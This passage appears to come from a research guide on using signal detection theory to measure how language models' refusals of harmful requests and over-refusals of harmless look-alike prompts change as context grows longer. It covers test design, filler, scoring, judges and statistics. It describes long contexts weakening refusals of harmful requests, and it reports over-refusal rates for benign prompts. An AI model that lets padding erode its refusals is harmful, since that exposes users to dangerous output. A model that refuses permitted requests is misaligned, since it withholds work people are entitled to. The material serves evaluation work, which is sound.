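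*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes the same problem with harmless prompts that have a stated protective purpose, such as requests for security measures to prevent something. Models almost never refused these prompts, but they refused about 18–20% of ambiguous prompts that shared sensitive keywords with their harmful partners.

A lure should therefore ask for the same kind of product as its partner. If the harmful request is for a message persuading a pensioner to reveal her bank details, the lure could ask for one persuading her to call her bank about a suspicious payment. Both ask for persuasive writing about a pensioner and a bank, and only the purpose differs.

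### Grading the items by testing them

Test writers can badly misjudge how borderline a request is. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sorted 300 requests into five levels of harm. Models refused 0.3% of the "borderline" requests (level 3) and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones (level 4). Using level 3 requests as lures would have kept the false-alarm rate near zero.

*RefusalBench* (2025) shows how to check an intensity scale. Its items are deliberately flawed questions rather than harmful requests, but the method works for both. Refusals increased from low to medium to high intensity in every model. The steepest increase, from low to medium, averaged 47 percentage points. Refusal rates at low intensity varied widely between models, however, so lures that suit one model may be useless for another. In one set, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the low-intensity questions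 and o4-mini refused 17.8%.

Older test sets may also be too easy. Jordan gave six recent models the harmless half of XSTest, a standard set of safe requests that sound dangerous, and they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests. The same models refused 6.2% to 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard, the source of the harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment, and 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer set.

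A researcher who needs new items can have a model write them, preferably from examples. Jordan wanted requests that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. Of the items written from a description of the target, 10% were usable. The share was 22.5% when Opus 5 was asked to write requests it would refuse, and 70% when the items were written from examples of requests Opus 5 had refused or answered.

A reasonable target at the shortest length is for the model to refuse about 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the lures. That gives a d′ of 1.68 and leaves both rates room to rise or fall. The items need to vary in difficulty because a model usually responds to a given item the same way every time. When Jordan repeated harmless requests that models had refused, only 2% to 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. Intermediate refusal rates therefore come mostly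 from combining items on either side of the threshold, so a test with many items of graded difficulty can detect a small shift in the threshold that a test with a few extreme items would miss.

After choosing items from a pilot, the researcher should run the short condition again, because items selected for their results on a few trials tend to give different results on the next ones. The requests Jordan selected for mixed responses had a compliance rate of 42.3% in the selection trials and 23.1% in a fresh run. If the pilot had served as the short condition of a length test, compliance would have appeared to drop 19 points even if length had no effect.

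### Running every item at every length

Each item should appear at every length, so that the long condition can't contain milder requests or odder lures than the short one. Zhang and colleagues sent the same requests with text alone, with an image and with filler text. In their test of safety classifiers, Chen and colleagues instead drew a separate sample of passages for each length. Random sampling makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but comparing each item with itself across lengths is much more precise.

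It is best to make each context length several times the previous one, for example 1,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The researcher should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because counts for the same text can differ between models. Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted their random filler to the model's tokenizer for only one of four models and advise caution in comparing the others. The longest input must also leave room for the reply.

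The shortest condition should contain a little filler too. Otherwise, comparing it with longer conditions would mix the effect of having any filler with the effect of having more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Gemma-3-12B, for example, 260 tokens of filler shifted the threshold almost as far as 1,037 did.

If all the 32,000-token inputs use the same novel as filler, an effect of the novel looks like an effect of length. Rotating several filler passages avoids this, as does making each short filler an excerpt from the longer one.

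### Choosing the filler and the item's position

No filler adds length alone. The table lists five common kinds with their side effects.

| Filler | How to make it | What it may change besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Draw from the tokenizer's vocabulary with a fixed seed | The input looks corrupted, which could cause refusals or failures |
| Unrelated prose | Take passages from novels or encyclopedia articles | Relatively little, so it is a good default |
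| Related prose | Take articles on the item's subject | Sensitive words surround the item |
| Conversation | Insert earlier requests and replies | The model has a record of previous refusals and answers |
| Example exchanges | Insert many requests with model answers | The model has a pattern to imitate |

Hadeliya and colleagues used the first three kinds. Their unrelated prose was fiction in five genres, and their related prose started from the Wikipedia page for each category of harm and branched out. They also tried a fourth kind, made of other task descriptions, which required an instruction to complete only one task and ignore the rest. A researcher using this kind would therefore need to include the same instruction at every length.

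In one of Chen and colleagues' conditions, the filler is related prose. A program finds the encyclopedia passages closest in meaning to each item. Unsafe items will then tend to get filler on darker subjects than safe ones, so a classifier that reacts to the filler will seem better at judging the items than it is. Researchers using a paired design can avoid this by giving both items in a pair the same filler.

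Adding filler before the item moves it further from the system prompt but leaves it next to the model's reply, while adding filler after the item moves it further from the reply. Chen and colleagues used five positions for the item, from the beginning of the context to the end. For a chat model, testing filler before the item and filler after it is enough to start with. The researcher should report the two separately because position can change the result.

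### Separating length from dilution

Ordinary padding increases length and dilution together. To separate the two, the researcher has to add more of the item as well as more filler. With an item of 200 tokens, four conditions cross two lengths with two shares:

| Total length | Copies of the item | Item's share of the context |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 5% |
| 4,000 tokens | 10 | 50% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8 | 5% |
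| 32,000 tokens | 80 | 50% |

A difference between the two lengths at the same share suggests an effect of length, while a difference between the two shares at the same length suggests dilution. But the amount of item text equals share times length, so length can't change while both the share and the amount stay fixed. Keeping the share constant in a longer context means adding item text. If the hit rate does not fall with 80 copies, the reason could be the preserved share or the model's 80 chances to notice the request.

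If the harmful requests are repeated, the lures should be repeated the same number of times. Eighty copies of any request look strange, and a model might refuse them for that reason, which would raise the hit rate without improving sensitivity. Chen and colleagues' published control repeats only unsafe passages, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate for repeated text. Another option is to write longer versions of both members of a pair, such as a long document for the model to edit in which every page is relevant to the request. This takes more work but looks more like real use.

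### Fixing the share of harmful material

Skinner and Giesbrecht list three ways to shift people's criterion: changing how common the targets are, the instructions or the rewards. In a model's context, the first corresponds to the share of earlier requests that are harmful, and the second to the system prompt. The system prompt should stay the same at every length, and so should the share of harmful requests, unless the researcher wants to study its effect.

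For the main test, the simplest share of harmful text in the filler is zero, though some fillers make this hard to achieve. Hadeliya and colleagues drew their filler tasks from both harmful and harmless sets, so a longer context contained more harmful tasks as well as more text. A rise in refusals might therefore be a response to the harmful filler rather than to the length. Chen and colleagues removed any encyclopedia passage flagged by at least one of a group of classifiers. This keeps harmful text out, but the group came from the same list as the classifiers they later tested. Removing text that those classifiers flag by mistake could make their false-alarm rates on long inputs look lower than they would be on ordinary documents.

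A second experiment can then vary the share of harmful requests, for example by including 0, 10 or 50 among 100 earlier requests. If it also varies context length, the researcher must choose between keeping the share constant, which means more harmful requests in longer contexts, and keeping the number constant, which means a falling share. The report should give both the share and the number, along with how the model responded to those requests in the transcript, because earlier refusals set a very different precedent from earlier compliant answers.

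If each run contains only one item, the model has no information about the proportion of harmful items in the test as a whole. A test with 850 lures and 200 harmful requests therefore doesn't in itself make harm seem rare.

### Fresh runs or repeated probes

The test can use fresh runs, described in the previous section, in which each copy of the model sees only one test item, or it can put many items into one conversation and track the refusal rate as the conversation grows. The second method takes less compute and is closer to some real conversations, but each response becomes part of the context for the next item.

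In Jordan's main experiment, one earlier exchange greatly changed how often models answered a request. The experiment uses the door-in-the-face technique from social psychology, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. The small requests were for opinions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a larger version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

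Asking and answering a neutral factual question first also lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Starting instead with a refused request on an unrelated subject raised compliance by 16.8 points in Opus 5 but lowered it by 30.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. These conversations had only two user turns, so a long context cannot explain the changes. On items from public test sets, the neutral question did not lower compliance, but an unrelated refusal generally still did.

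A researcher who wants to measure the effect of length should therefore use a fresh run for each probe. Repeated probes are better suited to studying how behavior develops over a conversation that includes the model's own refusals. Such a test should randomize the order of items across conversations and record the model's response preceding each probe. It should also treat the conversation as the unit of analysis, because probes in the same conversation are not independent observations.

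### Scoring at least four outcomes

A yes-or-no score hides several failures that could become more common in long contexts. At a minimum, the scorer should distinguish these outcomes:

- **Refusal:** the model declines, or withholds the core of what the user asked for.
- **Compliance:** the model provides it, with or without warnings.
- **Failed attempt:** the model tries to help but produces something wrong or incomplete.
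- **Unusable output:** the reply is empty, cut off, garbled or in a format that the scoring program can't read.

If the model tries to fulfill a harmful request and fails, the response counts as a miss because the model did not decline. A failed attempt may still do less damage than a competent answer, so a measure of harm can fall in long contexts even if the model declines just as often. Scoring the harmless items the same way helps show whether the model can still do such tasks at all.

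Keeping unusable output separate, as the previous section advised, can change d′ substantially. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of lures when its replies are readable, but 20% of its replies are unusable. Leaving those out gives a d′ of 2.93, counting them as refusals gives 2.33, and counting them as compliance gives 2.11. Chen and colleagues count an unparseable output as the wrong answer for that item, which would give 1.29. Leaving unusable replies out can also distort d′, since the items that cause them may be unusual, so the report should give the number of unusable replies for each kind of item and each context length.

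Some replies don't fit neatly into any column. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal. They used six categories, including separate ones for clarification and for limited, safe help. When Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals, the decision to count partial refusals or not changed the measured accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models. The scorer should keep the finer labels and compute d′ and c under each reasonable grouping. For models that carry out tasks with tools, the scorer should also record when the refusal came, because Hadeliya and colleagues found that some agents refused only after they had begun the harmful task.

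### Errors from string matching, filters and judges

The simplest way to score refusals is to search for standard opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan compared this string matching with the verdicts of two judge models over 7,664 prompts and found errors in both directions. String matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because Opus 5 phrases its refusals conversationally. The same problem could distort comparisons between context lengths within one model. If a long chat makes the model's tone more casual, string matching will report fewer refusals even if the model declines just as often.

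A refusal may also come from a provider's filter. In Jordan's data, a classifier stopped 794 of the prompts to Opus 5 and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the apparent refusals came from the filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter stopped 17.4% of requests and the model refused another 6.2%. Attributing all of these to the model would misclassify nearly three quarters of the false alarms. A filter and a model may respond differently to context length, so the report should give rates for both the whole service and the model's own replies. The provider's response codes usually identify the source of a refusal. Without them, a blocked request can look like a technical failure. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that Opus 5 returned nothing in 10 of 610 mental health conversations, and only the response code marked these as refusals.

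Output length limits can also produce empty replies, because some models use part of their token limit on hidden reasoning before they write anything visible. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini needed a limit of 2,048 tokens to produce any visible text. A long context might lengthen the reasoning, so the limit should be high and the same in every condition.

Judge models are better than string matching but also make mistakes. Jordan checked the two judges by labeling 100 replies by hand, mostly difficult ones. The judges agreed with each other on 89 and matched Jordan's label on 81 of those. In seven of the other eight, they labeled the reply a refusal or partial refusal where Jordan saw compliance.

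Mistaking compliant replies for refusals distorts low false-alarm rates the most. In the first section's example of a pure threshold shift, true d′ stays at 2.93. If the judge makes this mistake on 2% of compliant replies, measured d′ falls from 2.84 before the shift to 2.25 after it, and the shift looks partly like a loss of sensitivity.

The judge should see the test item and the reply but not the filler, because a long context could impair the judge as well as the model. Jordan and Hadeliya's team both did this. The researcher should also check a sample of the judgments by hand at each length. On requests from public test sets, Jordan's judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies after an earlier exchange, so judging was less reliable for direct requests.

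### Calculating the number of items

In the running example, lapses lower the false-alarm rate from 10% to 6.3%, while a loss of sensitivity with k unchanged leaves it at 10%. The number of lures has to be large enough to detect that small drop. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₁ − F₂)²

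With F₁ = 0.10 and F₂ = 0.063, n is about 850 lures at each length. Detecting a pure threshold shift, which lowers F to 0.004, would take only about 80.

The number of lures a test needs depends heavily on how often they draw refusals at the start. If lapses remove the same 37% of false alarms, the test needs about 4,600 lures when the starting rate is 2%, but only about 230 when it is 30%. Lures that draw more refusals therefore save far more money than longer item lists cost.

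The formula treats the two lengths as separate samples. If the same lures appear at both, a paired analysis can use fewer lures because it uses only the items whose response changed. About 210 lures would be enough in the best case, where lapses cause every change. Responses also change for other reasons, which pushes the number back toward 850. A pilot that runs each lure twice at the same length will show how often this happens.

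Repeating the same items is a poor substitute for using more items. In Jordan's experiment, the margin of error for the effect on Opus 5 was 19.4 percentage points with 10 items asked ten times each (100 trials), but 12.9 points with 60 items asked once each (60 trials).

The test can use fewer harmful requests than lures. About 20 are enough to detect a fall from 95% to 60%, but a useful estimate of d′ requires about 200. With 850 lures and 200 harmful requests, each run at the four lengths suggested above, the test takes 4,200 runs and about 177 million input tokens for one kind of filler. A researcher who also wants to vary position and filler can use a subset of the pairs. Runs at different lengths should alternate over the same days, because a provider may update the model during the test.

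### A checklist for judging a published test

- Does the test include harmless items that resemble the harmful ones, and did the model refuse at least several percent of them at the shortest length?
- Do harmful items and lures ask for the same kind of product?
- Did the same items appear at every length, and did the researchers run the short condition afresh after choosing them?
- Does the shortest condition contain some filler of the same kind as the longest?
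- Did both kinds of item get the same filler in the same positions?
- If the paper attributes an effect to dilution, did its control include harmless items?
- How much harmful material does the context contain, and does that amount change with length?
- Did each run contain one test item, or could earlier responses have affected later ones?
- Does the paper report failed attempts, unusable outputs and filter blocks separately from refusals?
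- Did someone check the judge by hand at both short and long lengths?
- Are there enough lures to detect the change in false alarms that each explanation predicts?

If the answer to the first question is "no", the test can't separate sensitivity from criterion, however well it does on the others. Most other faults still allow some conclusions. For instance, a paper that reports results only for harmful requests can still show that a model refuses fewer of them in long contexts, which may be reason enough to act before anyone knows the cause.

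## Estimating sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A finished test gives four counts for each context length: harmful requests refused, harmful requests answered, lures refused, and lures answered. The formulas from the first section turn these counts into d′ and a threshold, but z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, and every rate has sampling error.

### Corrected rates and their intervals

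The half-count correction from the discussion of rare false alarms, known as the log-linear correction, keeps z finite:

H = (harmful requests refused + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

F = (lures refused + 0.5) / (lures + 1)

Gupta and Tanwisuth use this correction, as do Zhang and colleagues. If a model refuses none of 850 lures, the correction makes the false-alarm rate F 0.06% instead of zero and the criterion k 3.24 instead of infinity.

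*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model judges building damage, corrects both rates whenever either is 0 or 1, on the grounds that a symmetric correction cannot bias c. But it can when the two kinds of item differ in number. A model that makes no mistakes on 200 harmful requests and 850 lures gets a c of 0.22, because the correction pulls the rate from the smaller sample further toward 50%. To limit this bias, researchers should use the same numbers of items at every length and correct every rate, not only the extreme ones.

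The correction also puts a ceiling on d′, which is lower for smaller tests. The flawless model in this example scores 6.05, but it would score 3.57 on only 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, the number that all 13 of Gupta and Tanwisuth's models had in common. Values near the ceiling therefore can't be compared between tests of different sizes.

A quick approximation of the sampling error is often enough. The variance of z(p) is about p(1 − p)/(nφ²), where n is the number of items and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(p). The variance of d′ is the sum of the variances for H and F. If a model refuses 95% of 200 harmful requests and 10% of 850 lures, the 95% interval is about 2.6 to 3.2 for d′ and 1.17 to 1.40 for k. The interval for k is narrower because k depends only on the lures, which outnumber the harmful requests.

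A bootstrap is better because it can take account of the same items appearing at every length. It has four steps:

1. Draw 200 harmful requests at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the lures.
2. Keep each item's responses at all lengths together.
3. Recompute d′, k and c at each length, and the differences between lengths.
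4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Zhang and colleagues resampled in this way, keeping each request's two answers together. If every harmful request has its own lure, the two should be resampled as a pair. In *Represented but misread*, a study of how training changes models' judgments, Laubrock (2026) similarly resampled whole groups of texts that came from the same original.

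Comparing two conditions requires an interval for the difference between them. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, compares two generations of DeepSeek's model, with abstaining as the "yes" response. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. A paired bootstrap over their 526 shared runs gave an interval of 0.14 to 0.41 for the rise in c, so the newer model was very probably readier to act.

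### A regression across context lengths

If d′ and k change gradually, a regression that uses every length at once estimates the trend more precisely than a comparison of the two ends. A probit regression suits signal detection theory because it predicts z of the probability of refusal:

z(probability of refusal) = b₀ + b₁X + b₂L + b₃XL

X is 0 for a lure and 1 for a harmful request. L is the number of doublings from the shortest length, log₂(length / shortest length).

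For lures, the equation reduces to z(F) = b₀ + b₂L. Since k = −z(F), each doubling of length changes the threshold k by −b₂, so a negative length coefficient b₂ means that the threshold rises. Subtracting this equation from the one for harmful requests gives d′ = b₁ + b₃L, so the interaction coefficient b₃ is the change in sensitivity per doubling.

Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests and 85 of 850 lures at 1,000 tokens, and 120 and 34 of them at 128,000 tokens, which is seven doublings. If it changes steadily in between, the coefficients are b₀ = −1.28, b₁ = 2.93, b₂ = −0.067 and b₃ = −0.132, and the four lengths look like this:

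| Length in tokens | Harmful refused | Lures refused | d′ | k | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 10.0% | 2.93 | 1.28 | −0.18 |
| 8,000 | 85.3% | 6.9% | 2.53 | 1.48 | 0.22 |
| 32,000 | 74.2% | 5.3% | 2.27 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| 128,000 | 60.0% | 4.0% | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Between the shortest and longest contexts, the threshold k rises by 0.47 and sensitivity d′ falls by 0.92. If we use only those two lengths and treat them as separate samples, the margins of error are about 0.19 for k and 0.39 for d′, so neither change is likely to be chance. Lowering the threshold enough to restore a 95% hit rate on the longest inputs would raise their false-alarm rate to 36%.

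The meaning of b₂ depends on the coding of X. Many analysts code lures as −½ and harmful requests as +½. This leaves b₃ the same, but the length coefficient becomes −0.133 because it now measures the change in c, half of which comes from the rise in k and half from the fall in d′. Two researchers could therefore analyze the same data and report threshold effects that differ by a factor of two, so a paper should state its coding.

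The regression also assumes that each doubling of context length has the same effect. Plotting the separate estimates of d′ and k against length shows whether this is reasonable. If performance is steady up to 32,000 tokens and then drops sharply, a separate term for each length describes it better than a straight line.

Because the same items recur, many analysts would give each item its own intercept (a random effect). The coefficients are then in units of how much a model's responses vary when the same item is repeated. Models usually give the same item the same response, so this variation is small and the coefficients come out larger. Dividing them by √(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the item intercepts, returns them to the scale of d′. It is simpler to fit the regression without item intercepts and compute confidence intervals by resampling items.

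### Lapses as further unknowns

In research on human vigilance, allowing for lapses has explained several declines that had looked like lost sensitivity. If a model lapses on a share λ of trials and refuses on a share g of those, the observed rates H′ and F′ are mixtures:

H′ = (1 − λ)H + λg

F′ = (1 − λ)F + λg

H and F are the rates on the trials where the model did process the request, and they determine the true d′ and c. Two observed rates can't determine four unknowns (d′, c, λ and g), or even three if the researcher assumes a value for g. The lapse rate of 37% in the first section's example, with observed rates of 60% and 6.3%, was therefore only one of many possibilities:

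| Lapse rate λ | Refusals on lapsed trials g | True d′ | True c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.78 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0% | 2.09 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.42 | 0.69 |
| 37% | 0% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

All four rows fit the two observed rates exactly, and more items of the same kind would not help to choose between them. But the two rates do limit how often the model can lapse. Subtracting one equation from the other gives H′ − F′ = (1 − λ)(H − F). Since H − F can't exceed 1, λ can be at most 1 − (H′ − F′), which is 46% for the rates above. For a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of lures, the limit is 15%, so a model that performs well on short inputs can't be lapsing often on them.

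Plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests can settle the question. If the model never misjudges them when it reads them, it refuses the harmful ones at a rate of T = 1 − λ(1 − g) and the harmless ones at a rate of B = λg. Hence

λ = 1 − (T − B) and g = B/λ.

If the model in the table refuses 84% of the plainly harmful requests and 4% of the plainly harmless ones, λ and g are both 20%, and the third row is correct.

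With several grades of harmfulness in between, the researcher can fit the whole curve:

probability of refusal = λg + (1 − λ)Φ[a(x − τ)]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The item's grade is x, the slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the grade at which the model would refuse half the time if it never lapsed. The curve has four parameters, so fitting it requires at least four grades, and checking the fit requires more.

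The grades should come from refusals measured at short context lengths, preferably from other models, because labels can be badly spaced. In Gondil's data, the step from "borderline" to "likely harmful" covers 2.9 units of z.

The method assumes that lapses are equally common on all items. In a long document, a model may overlook a blatantly harmful request less often than a subtler one, in which case the obvious items will give too low an estimate of λ. The estimate can also be too high, because a model can misjudge an item that seemed obvious to the person who wrote it, and the error is then counted as a lapse. Running the same items with several different filler passages helps to distinguish misjudgments from lapses. If the model misses the same items whatever the filler, it is probably misjudging them, since lapses should fall on different items each time.

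A researcher can also estimate lapses from an ROC curve. Each threshold yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate but adds only one unknown, its own position. If d′, λ and g are the same at every threshold, three thresholds give six rates for six unknowns, and a fourth allows a test of the fit. A classifier's scores provide enough thresholds, but with a chat model the researcher would have to vary the system prompt. The types of prompt that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested differed by at most 0.25 in average c, so the points on the curve may lie too close together to be useful. The prompts must also not change sensitivity or lapses, which the researcher can't assume.

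### Unequal spreads

So far, we have assumed that harmful and harmless requests have the same spread on the evidence scale. Harmful requests may well vary more, since a test can contain both blatant and carefully worded ones. Researchers check this with a z-ROC, a graph of z(H) against z(F) at several thresholds. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope s is the spread of the harmless requests divided by the spread of the harmful ones, so a slope of 1 means the spreads are equal.

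When s is not 1, a change of threshold alone changes d′. Take the usual starting point of 95% and 10%, and let s be 0.6. If the threshold rises until the hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.02%, and d′ climbs from 2.93 to 3.85 although the two distributions haven't moved. A real loss of sensitivity could hide behind such a rise. The measure d_a avoids the problem by using an average of the two spreads:

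d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

In this example, d_a is 2.93 before and after the shift. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the formula with s in front of z(H) instead, which is correct only if s is the inverse ratio.

A researcher can't estimate s from a single pair of rates, but can try several values. In the regression example, sensitivity fell by 0.92 with a slope of 1. The fall in d_a would be 1.35 with a slope of 0.6 and 0.60 with a slope of 1.4, so sensitivity falls in all three cases, but the size of the fall depends on the assumed slope.

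*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a later study of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, reports that equal-variance and unequal-variance estimates nearly agreed for two models but were 1.60 and 1.97 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli attributes this gap to Mistral's unequal spreads, but part of it may come from how the two studies grouped confidence values into bins. The earlier study used equal-width bins and found that using bins with equal numbers of trials, as in the later study, lowered Mistral's d_a to between 1.45 and 1.59.

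### Pooling unlike items or models

Pooling counts from different kinds of item can also distort d′. For example, a model might have the same d′ of 2.93 on two topics but different thresholds, so that it refuses 99.6% of harmful requests and 39% of lures on weapons, but 74% and 1% on fraud. Pooling the counts gives 87% and 20%, and a d′ of 1.96. If a long context made the model stricter about weapons and more lenient about fraud, the pooled d′ would fall even if sensitivity had not changed on either topic. Computing d′ for each topic and averaging the results avoids this problem, as does giving each topic its own threshold in the regression.

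Averaging over models can hide an effect completely when the models shift in opposite directions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the blank image made 10 of 22 model settings clearly stricter and 7 clearly more lenient. The mean absolute shift was 0.42, but the mean signed shift was −0.01.

The value of d′ also depends on the items as much as on the model. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted their analysis to the 28 requests that all their models had answered, the absolute values changed, although system prompts still had a larger effect on c than on d′. A d′ of 3 on one set of requests is a poor guide to how a model would do on a harder set. Comparing the same items across context lengths avoids most of this problem.

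### Does signal detection theory fit language models?

The theory predicts that telling an observer that signals are common will move the criterion without changing d′, and that stronger evidence will produce more "yes" responses.

Laubrock tested the first prediction by asking six open models, both before and after post-training, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Some prompts stated that AI had written 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the criterion had no room to move. In the 14 comparisons without any such saturation, the criterion moved reliably in all 14, and d′ moved reliably in three.

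That supports the theory well as an approximation. Across all 72 comparisons, however, d′ changed reliably in 28, when chance would produce about four. The changes averaged 0.14 and had no consistent direction. A difference in d′ of 0.1 or 0.2 between two context lengths could therefore accompany a change mainly in bias, even if the interval for that difference excludes zero.

Laubrock also compared the models with an ideal observer, whose odds of answering "AI" would rise sixteenfold between the two prompts. In models without post-training, the log-odds shifted by only 6% to 51% as much as the ideal observer's. In five of the six post-trained models, they shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much, although the exact amount depended on the wording. Assistants can thus overreact to information about how common something is, at least when the prompt states it outright. This result doesn't show whether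 they react the same way to a long run of harmless requests.

Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next token, can shift measured sensitivity as well as the criterion. Cacioli tested this on factual questions in 168,000 trials with three small models at seven temperatures. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. As temperature rose, the criterion became stricter, from about −2.9 to −1.4 at the extremes, and sensitivity, measured as the area under the ROC curve, rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

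The reason is that temperature changed the answers themselves, and so changed which trials counted as signals. This doesn't apply directly to refusals, because a request is harmful or harmless whatever the model replies. Still, temperature should stay the same at every context length. The z-ROC slopes are a stronger reason for caution. They ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the 42 conditions, always below 1, so equal spreads were a poor assumption for these models on this task. These results don't show what the slopes are for refusals.

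In an exploratory check, Cacioli found that a system prompt asking for caution barely changed the criterion but lowered sensitivity (d_a) by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth found nearly the reverse for refusals, so a prompt's effect has to be measured for each task.

The second prediction, about stronger evidence, needs a scale of evidence that doesn't come from the model. Dong and colleagues built one for their diagnostic, FlipAct, which asks whether using a certain tool would be wise in a certain situation. Each situation has a number v for how far something is from normal, and each tool moves that number by a known amount m. The evidence score is the improvement the tool would bring:

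ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a v of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to normal and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that subtracts 3 makes it worse and scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, with a v of 3, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. The four questions require the same knowledge of the tools, so the answer depends only on the state of the room.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of "yes" answers across 1,880 questions. The curve's slope is the sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is the criterion. A probit curve would have nearly the same shape, but logistic coefficients are about 1.7 times as large. The study covered 44 models, and in most model families the larger models had steeper slopes. The slopes also agreed with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion did not carry over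 in the same way. On one of those tests it had a correlation of −0.01 with the FlipAct criterion, so a threshold measured on one set of tasks does not establish the model's threshold in general.

The shape of the curves fits the theory less well. The rate of "yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and no model's rate was reliably higher at +3 than at +1. The models' answers depended on whether an action would help but not on how much. In 9 of the 21 models with a well-measured criterion, the rate never reached 50%, so the crossing point is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

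Frequent lapses would make a curve level off near 50%, but other causes can too, such as a preference for the word "no". To measure this preference, Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant acting. The preference explained most of the apparent reluctance to act in 4 of 16 models, while the other 12 were still reluctant after accounting for it. A classifier that answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text is unsafe could have the same bias, and reversing its question would reveal it.

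Gondil applied the theory to a different ability, that of models to predict their own refusals. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received it in a fresh conversation. The signal is a request that the model refuses, and a prediction of refusal counts as a "yes" response. d′ ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29 but predicted refusal so readily, with a c of −0.86, that it was right only 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 88.9% of the time despite its lower d′.

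Near the boundary, on requests that a model refused some of the time, d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. Some of that drop comes from how the items were selected, because requests with similar refusal rates are harder to tell apart than a mixture of extremes. Even the groups that a model nearly always answered or nearly always refused had a d′ of only 1.5 to 2.8, below most of the overall values.

Anyone comparing the criteria in these papers needs to check the signs, because a positive value can mean opposite things:

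| Source | "Yes" response | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Refusing | Reluctant to refuse |
| Zhang and colleagues, threshold shift | Refusing | Refuses more than before |
| *AgentAbstain* | Abstaining | Leans toward acting |
| Cacioli | Treating an answer as correct | Strict about doing so |
| Laubrock | Saying that AI wrote the text | Leans toward "human" |
| Dong and colleagues | Using the tool | Reluctant to act |
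| Gondil | Predicting a refusal | Leans toward predicting compliance |

### What answer probabilities and internal probes add

A refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, but the model computes graded quantities on the way to it. The easiest to use are the logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. If a classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", the log-probability of "unsafe" minus that of "safe" gives each item a position on a line. The researcher can then draw a complete ROC curve from one run and estimate s. With equal spreads, the area under that curve (AUC) also gives sensitivity directly:

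d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Log-probabilities can rank texts even when the model's answer never changes. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 main conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, but the log-probabilities still ranked them. The model must put a reasonable share of its probability on the two expected answers, and Laubrock set the minimum at 30%. For a chat model, the log-probabilities for a question such as "Is this request harmful?" measure a judgment about harm, which may differ from the decision to refuse.

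Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is less useful. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, which leaves few usable thresholds.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see whether they contain some piece of information. Laubrock's probes told AI-written chat messages from human ones with a median d′ of 1.35. When the post-trained models answered the same question in words, d′ was below zero in five of six cases, which means they tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. The choice of threshold can't explain this result, because it doesn't change the order of the items.

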